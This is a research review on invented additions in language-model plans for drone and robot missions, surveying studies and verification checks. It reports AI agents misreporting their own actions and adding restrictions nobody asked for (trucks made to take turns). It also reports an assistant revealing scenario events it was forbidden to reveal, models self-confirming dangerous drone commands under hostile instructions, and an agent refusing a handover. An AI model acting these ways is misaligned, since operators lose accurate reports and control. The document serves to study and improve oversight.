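Each person did the task four times, with few or many threats and with or without an assistant built on OpenAI models. The assistant suggested the next step whenever the situation changed and answered typed questions. The easy version had five threats in ten minutes, one after another, and the hard version had 14, some at the same time. The table gives the average percentage of threats that people dealt with.

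| Condition | Investigated, no assistant | Investigated, with assistant | Resolved, no assistant | Resolved, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few threats | 100 | 96 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Many threats | 83.6 | 67.1 | 42.1 | 41.4 |

The assistant did not help people resolve more threats or respond faster. When there were many threats, people investigated significantly fewer of them when they had the assistant. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at it, and about a quarter less time looking at the simulation than they did without it, but typically asked it only one real question per session. They also trusted it less when they were busy, which is when an assistant ought to be most useful.

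Most of the model's suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, but its logs also contained invented facts. It told one user that the main entrance was on the north side of the site, where the map showed water. Its instructions described the site only in general terms. When asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes, although its instructions listed one unit of each type. The researchers had forbidden it to reveal future events, which it could read in the scenario files, but it sometimes revealed them when users asked.

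The assistant was a prototype with a plain text window, and beginners had to learn it along with everything else, so a better design might do less harm. The researchers found the inventions by reading the logs and did not measure how many participants noticed them. Anyone who looked at the map could have ruled out the invented northern entrance, but a person under pressure might well believe in the invented second armed unit until they tried to send it.

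### The planner reports on its own work

Operators who can't watch a machine depend on its report, which often comes from the model that made the error, as with the simulated drone that never flew north. When the error is an invented restriction, the report may even be accurate. If the model adds a ten-minute limit to the specification and the drones fly for ten minutes, the planner's record will show the mission as complete.

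Reports of single steps can be wrong too. In a small preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the agents' most common error was to describe one action and carry out another. Some users also overlooked the original mistake because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself later. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant added side dishes to a pizza order. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but there were only two.

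Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found 6,623 reported failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. In 10.3% of these failures, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. Only 1.8% of the failures were plans that contained unexpected or unnecessary work. Such plans may be rare, or they may often go unnoticed, since users can only report failures they notice.

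The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to read descriptions of failures and rate how serious each would be and how easy to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, those rated more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice (the rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order). These ratings are opinions about written scenarios and don't measure what people catch in practice. Before they saw the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure of this sort from their own experience.

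### Two trucks that took turns

Software can check a plan much faster than an operator can, but it usually compares the plan with the planner's own specification. In one example from Dai and colleagues, the order was for two trucks to drive to their destinations in parallel and for a robotic arm to then unload them. The planner wrote a tree of sequential and parallel tasks, along with formulas about timing and distance. One program looked for contradictions between the tree and the formulas. Another then searched for movements that satisfied the formulas and were physically possible for the machines. If it found none, it reported the reason to the planner.

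The trucks' direct routes crossed, and both trucks would have reached the crossing at the same moment, so the software reported a collision. In some runs, the planner responded by having the trucks drive one after the other, although the operator had asked for them to move at the same time. The new plan was safe and physically possible, so the software produced the movements without reporting a failure. The researchers caught the change because they also compared the results with the original order, using scripts and their own inspection.

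By the tracing questions, this is not a pure invention, because something in the scene gave the planner a reason to make one truck wait. But the order had already settled the matter, and the planner replaced a stated requirement with a restriction nobody had set. An operator could have spotted the contradiction by rereading the order. The ten-minute limit is harder to spot because it contradicts nothing. The automatic checks missed even the contradiction.

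Software can detect such a change when the order includes a number. The fullest version of the order also required the trucks to arrive within 20 seconds. Each direct route is about 14 metres long and the trucks travel at one metre per second, so taking turns would need about 28 seconds. The software rejects that plan as long as the deadline stays in the formulas. In the researchers' worked example, two rounds of error reports led the planner to routes of 20 metres each, on which the trucks use the same stretch of road at different times. The software can test "in parallel" only if the planner writes a formula for it.

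In the main test with GPT-5, the software found workable movements in 128 of 140 runs, and 123 of those did what the order asked. None of the other five involved the trucks, so the truck failures presumably came from other models or settings. Only 4% of these apparent successes were wrong, but the software gave the same signal for all 128, so operators could not use it to identify the five failures.

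Ordinary software has the same weakness. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how an agent from Lovable, a company whose product writes apps from descriptions, got an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the building or publishing process caught the error. More than 170 apps were published with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

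### Which inventions come to light by themselves

Some inventions need no check, because the plan fails without the invented thing. The four inventions from the industrial site run from the most obvious to the least:

| Invented entry | How the operator could find out |
|---|---|
| Land on the guardhouse roof | The drone can't complete the step |
| Follow any vehicle that leaves | The drone's position on a map shows that it has left the gate |
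| The gate closes at 18:00 | Someone knows the opening hours or checks the van |
| Finish within ten minutes | Another record, such as a gate camera, shows the lorry |

The invented time limit does not depend on anything at the site, so it would cause a visible problem only if no plan could meet it. The planner would then report that the task was impossible, and the operator might believe it.

A missing object doesn't always stop the machine either, as with the planner that turned on the shower. Inventions that exist only as text, like the false police tip, can last longest, because a form accepts any text and the agent keeps working.

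### What nobody has tested on operators of uncrewed systems

No published study seems to have planted an invented detail in a plan, given the plan to drone operators, and recorded whether they noticed. The studies of plans and agents used office workers, paid online volunteers, students and researchers. Price and colleagues came closest, with a simulated drone and patrol boat, but their ten participants were beginners and the inventions were accidental rather than planted.

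Trained operators might do better because they know how long a watch usually lasts and what their aircraft can do, or worse because they have seen many good plans from the same planner. The older research gives some reason to expect worse, since professional pilots made automation errors too. Researchers also haven't measured whether an operator in charge of ten vehicles reads a specification as carefully as an operator in charge of one, or how far trust falls after an operator first discovers an invented detail.

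Armed forces may not be collecting this evidence themselves. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how its new AI tools affected the people who used them. A former senior official suggested that the urgency of deployment might explain why. The article also cites Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results.

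In a simple, direct test, operators would review several copies of the gate order's specification and approve or reject each one before launch. Some copies would include the invented guardhouse, pursuit, closing time or ten-minute limit, and others would include no inventions. The copies without inventions would show how often operators reject a sound plan.

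## Checks that bring invented additions to light

Operators would probably find more of the planted inventions in such a test if software first flagged the entries worth questioning. Several kinds of software could do this, though researchers built most of them to catch wrong translations or unsafe commands. Hardly anyone has counted how many invented additions these tools find, so most of the figures here are for related errors. The order to the two drones at the north gate shows how each check would treat an invention.

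### Linking each entry to its words

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) is a tool that uses a language model to translate a sentence into linear temporal logic, the notation the household planners used for their goals. The model writes a formula and a list of pairs, each matching a phrase from the sentence with the part of the formula that expresses it. For example, it matches "do not hold at the same time" with !(g0 & g1), which means that g0 and g1 are not both true. Users can edit, delete or add pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again using the corrected pairs.

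Suppose a planner turns "Check the north gate and report vehicles" into a formula with four pieces. Here G means "at all times", F means "at some point", and F≤600 means "within 600 seconds".

| Piece of the formula | Meaning | Words in the order | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| F gate | A drone reaches the north gate | "Check the north gate" | |
| G (vehicle → F report) | A report follows whenever a drone sees a vehicle | "report vehicles" | |
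| G (separation ≥ 10) | The drones stay ten metres apart in height | None | Standing rule |
| F≤600 landed | Both drones land within ten minutes | None | None |

Two entries match no words in the order, but only the time limit is invented. A tool that traced entries to the order alone would flag both, and on a real mission it would flag every warranted inference too. If the tool also accepted standing rules and the scene as sources, the operator would have only the time limit to question. The misreading of "vehicles" would instead show up as the word paired with the two drones.

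The weakness is that the model supplies the pairs, so it could match the word "check" with the ten-minute limit because a check sounds brief. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the order, but not that they support the entry. Cosler and colleagues also don't require the pairs to cover the whole formula, so if a piece has no matching words, the model may only have left out the pair. Designers could require a source for every piece, but they would have to accept "none" as an answer, or the model might invent sources as readily as Usman's models invented public reactions.

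To test the tool, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected a model to translate badly. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, got 16 right, and the total rose to 31 after the researchers corrected pairs in up to three rounds. They could compare the results with the experts' own formulas, so the gain shows that errors are easy to fix once somebody has noticed them, but not how often a user would notice. The test also didn't count invented additions separately, though one error came close to being one. The model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as a formula in which both must hold all the time, although the sentence doesn't require *a* to hold.

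### Translating the specification back

Readback misses additions because the planner repeats the operator's words and not its own specification. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one language model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares that description with the request. For the gate order, the first model might write that the drones visit the gate, report any vehicle they see, keep ten metres apart and land within ten minutes. The second model could then catch the ten-minute limit, which is not in the order.

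The first model must not be given the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is more likely to interpret the specification as describing sorting. When the researchers gave the first model the request, the share of faulty specifications that the second model caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications, all program contracts or mathematical theorems. The score averaged the share of correct specifications that the method accepted and the share of faulty ones that it rejected. It ranged from 87.9% to 93.1%, depending on the formal language, which was 8.2 to 9.8 points better than asking one model directly whether the request and specification matched. The gain depends heavily on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 91.4% to 94.8% when asked directly, and a version of the two-step method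 added at most 3.9 points. They also cite an earlier comparison, on theorems that a model had written, in which translating back did clearly worse than asking directly.

For robots, false alarms may matter more than average performance. The method accepted 77.8% to 91.7% of the correct specifications, so an operator would have to check roughly one in ten to one in five of them unnecessarily. Most of the faults were reversed, weakened or altered statements, and few resembled a restriction that nobody had asked for. An added time limit should be easier to spot than a wrong number deep inside a theorem, but nobody has tested that.

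### Closed lists of commands

A planner can't invent an action if the software accepts only actions on a list. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice interface that accepts 13 actions, including inspect, survey, land, abort and status. The language model turns the operator's speech into four fields: the action, the drone or team that should carry it out, any further details, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the action is unclear, the model has to write "unknown".

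The software then rejects any action that the drone can't perform at that moment, such as landing when it is already on the ground. If the order could apply to several drones, the software asks which one. It carries out an ordinary command if the model's confidence is high, asks for confirmation if it is moderate, and asks the operator to repeat the order if it is low. Critical commands such as abort need confirmation at any confidence level.

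For the gate order, "Check the north gate" fits the inspect action, and the software would ask which drone to send. But no action on the list is for reporting vehicles. The nearest is status, and if that means the drone's own condition, the list steers the model towards the misreading in which the drones report their own position and battery level. The details field is a bigger problem because it isn't limited to a fixed list of values, so the model could add a ten-minute limit to a valid inspection.

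The researchers tested the system on synthetic speech in 11 accents, with and without background noise. The table gives results for the better version, in which the model could correct likely mishearings such as "drone too".

| What the system got right | Clean audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 91.5% | 84.6% |
| The drone or team | 75.4% | 70.4% |
| Both | 70.5% | 62.9% |

The rate of wrongly executed critical commands was 7.4% with clean audio and 15.3% with noise. Most of these errors began with a misheard word, not an invention. The researchers removed the drone's name from some commands, so that the model had to infer it from the context or answer "unknown", but they don't give separate results for these. They also don't report whether high confidence scores went with correct answers. The same model interprets the order and produces the score, so it may also be confident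 about what it invents.

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) checks whole plans for groups of robots against a list of what they may contain. The language model writes a behaviour tree, a branching arrangement of actions and conditions, and a program called a parser blocks the tree from running if it is badly formed or contains anything that isn't on the list. When the researchers gave a 10-billion-parameter model no examples, the parser accepted none of its trees for 50 test commands. It accepted 72% after they trained the model on 2,063 made-up commands and trees, and 98% when the prompt also included two examples. Majeed and Majid don't count unlisted actions separately, so many of the rejected trees may have had only formatting errors.

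The parser can't check what an action is for. Suppose the list of permitted actions includes flying to a point, searching for a target and approaching it. A planner can then build "follow any vehicle that leaves" from permitted actions alone, by repeating the search and the approach. The parser would also accept the household planner's step of turning on the shower, because the robot may turn things on and the shower exists. If the list also covers places, the parser will catch the guardhouse. Majeed and Majid say that a tree the parser accepts may still not do what the operator meant, and they leave that check to future work.

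### Two readings of the same order

A model can fail to detect errors in its own plan. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) therefore give a farmer's order to two separate agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4. One writes the plan for the robot, and the other writes a specification in linear temporal logic without seeing the plan. At the start, the agents share only the number of tasks each found in the order, because the researchers noticed that sharing more made one agent copy the other's interpretation.

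Once the numbers agree, a program generates examples of what the specification allows, such as driving to the northernmost tree, reading the temperature and then measuring carbon dioxide. GPT-5, a third model from another company, judges whether these examples fit the farmer's words. If it approves, a model checker checks every possible run of the plan for violations of the specification.

The researchers tried 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts ended with a plan that passed every check and did what the user wanted. The system found 16 conflicts and resolved ten of them. One order asked for two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree or two. GPT-5 rejected the first specification, and the agent corrected it. The four missions that came from farmers succeeded every time, without conflicts.

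This system would have a good chance of catching an invented pursuit at the gate, because a plan that includes one has an extra task and its task count would differ from the specification's. But the system treats any early disagreement as the fault of the specification, so the second agent tries again and could resolve the disagreement by reading a pursuit into the order as well. The ten-minute limit is harder to catch because it adds no task. Linear temporal logic describes the sequence of events but doesn't measure time, so a plan that stops early can satisfy a specification that never mentions time.

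The two agents can also accept the same false premise. One farmer asked for 300 feet of seeds in a row, although his field measured only about 285 by 275 feet and both agents had its dimensions. The results list a mission to plant 300 feet of long beans, apparently this one, as successful in all five attempts.

How often two models share an error depends on which models they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so the two best models may not give independent opinions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one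 model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair.

Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models make the same errors, because there are only a few wrong options to choose from. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models write their own answers to trivia and science questions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen got wrong in the same way every time. An invented time limit isn't picked from a list either, but different models could easily choose the same round number, such as ten minutes. In the colouring puzzles, models from several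 companies did invent the same edge.

### Asking several times

A planner that makes up a value may make up a different one next time. Farquhar and colleagues use this to find arbitrary answers. Their method asks a model the same question repeatedly, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they are spread. The measure is called semantic entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … )

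Each *p* is the share of answers in one group. Suppose a planner expands the gate order ten times. Five specifications have no time limit, three have a ten-minute limit and two have a fifteen-minute limit. The entropy is then about 1.5 bits, and the operator gets a warning about the time limit. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero.

Agreement doesn't show that an entry has support, because the entropy is also zero if the planner invents "ten minutes" all ten times. Tan and colleagues separated the errors that a model repeated in all of 15 extra attempts from those that varied. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors, which is about the same as guessing or worse.

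Repeated errors also make up a larger share of errors in larger models, because varying errors declined as the models grew while repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The models came from 2025 or earlier and answered factual questions, but if planners behave similarly, repeating the order will help less as models improve.

Asking the model whether its own answer was true did slightly better on repeated errors, with scores between 0.53 and 0.75. This fits the mixed results of self-correction in the household tests. A more successful detector examined the internal states of a second model as it read the first model's answer. Combining this with the same kind of signal from the first model raised the score on repeated errors in every comparison, in one case from 0.79 to 0.87. This approach requires training and access to the models' internals, which most commercial providers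 don't offer.

Resampling also flags harmless choices. A planner might put the drones at 30 and 45 metres in one attempt and at 40 and 55 in the next, and either would do. Resampling is most useful for real gaps, such as how long to watch the gate. If the attempts give five, ten and twenty minutes, the operator can see that the order doesn't settle the duration. Generating ten specifications takes about ten times as much computing as generating one.

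### Asking the operator to confirm

All of these checks flag suspected additions, and someone has to decide what to do about them. Some systems show the plan to the operator. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a drone system that proposes a plan and flies it only after the operator explicitly approves it. According to the paper, this completely removes the risk that the language model's errors will affect the flight. This can be true only if the operator catches every error, and people often approve flawed plans that read well.

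An operator would have less to review if the confirmation screen showed only the entries without a source. For the gate order, it could show "Not in your order: land within ten minutes" and offer to keep or remove the limit. Nobody seems to have tested such a screen on invented additions.

It also matters who confirms an action. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface*, built a server that stands between a language model and a drone. Before a dangerous action, such as cutting the motors, the server describes the consequences in plain language and requires a second request. But the description goes to the language model, and in simulated tests with hostile instructions some models confirmed the action themselves. The researchers conclude that the second step would have to reach a person by a separate route. The server's fixed limits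 on height, speed and area held every time, whatever commands the model sent. These limits would stop a drone from following a vehicle out of the permitted area, but not from pursuing it within the area.

These automatic checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds per request across 80,551 requests, less than a thousandth of the time a model request typically took. Review by an operator takes much longer. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), people approved a list of steps before robots took apart an electric-car battery. They needed about 198 seconds on average from order to action, compared with roughly 300 seconds for planning by hand, and reported a low workload. The pilot covered only 14 orders and had no comparison group.

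Several small confirmations may be better than one big one. *When Should Users Check?* also reports an experiment with 48 people, in which confirming at intermediate steps cut task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Confirmation is harder after a plan has failed. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a group of robots, and physiological measurements indicated more pressure when a plan failed and they had to return to the language model. An operator under that pressure is likely to read a new specification less carefully than the first one.

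### Flying the plan in simulation first

Simulating the plan exposes inventions that make it fail or behave oddly. A simulation would have shown that the drone never flew north, as long as somebody checked the simulated position and not the model's report. It would also show a drone leaving the gate to follow a lorry, but only if the simulation includes a lorry that leaves.

To expose the ten-minute limit, the simulator must send a vehicle after the drones have left. Suppose the batteries allow 25 minutes at the gate, ignoring travel, and the simulator sends one vehicle at a random moment in that time. The vehicle arrives after the limit in 60% of runs, so the chance that ten runs all fail to expose it is about 1 in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰). The simulator must also count an unreported vehicle as a failure. If it uses the planner's specification to define success, a flight that ends after ten minutes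 will always pass.

Simulation doesn't reproduce everything in a real flight. In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan used GPT-4o to coordinate three drones searching an area together. In simulation, the agents divided up the route, took over from a drone with a low battery and often solved problems that their instructions didn't cover. The team then made four live flights, with a safety pilot for each drone.

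Two flights succeeded, though one drone missed its last waypoint in the wind and its pilot had to bring it back. In the other two, the supervising agent refused to take control after take-off and reported that safety conditions hadn't been met. The researchers suspected that the aircraft had reported its altitude wrongly, in which case the agent had grounds for refusing, though an operator might take the refusal for an invented restriction. Changing the code after the first refusal didn't help, and the handover worked again only after the researchers revised the agent's safety instructions.

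The operator repeated the command after the refusal. Ludwig and colleagues took this as a sign that the system needed clearer confirmations and another way to control the drones. If a message had included the altitude reading behind the refusal, the operator could have checked that reading.

Ramos Silva and Burke had better results on real aircraft. After more than 1,000 simulated flights, models from five companies completed a mission they hadn't seen before on real drones in all ten attempts. The missions were short, however. In simulation, a script with no language model completed a 37.8-minute survey, but six of nine attempts failed when a model supervised the same mission. The researchers treat their live flights as demonstrations and don't calculate success rates from them, because each flight needs a charged battery and a safety pilot and might break an aircraft.
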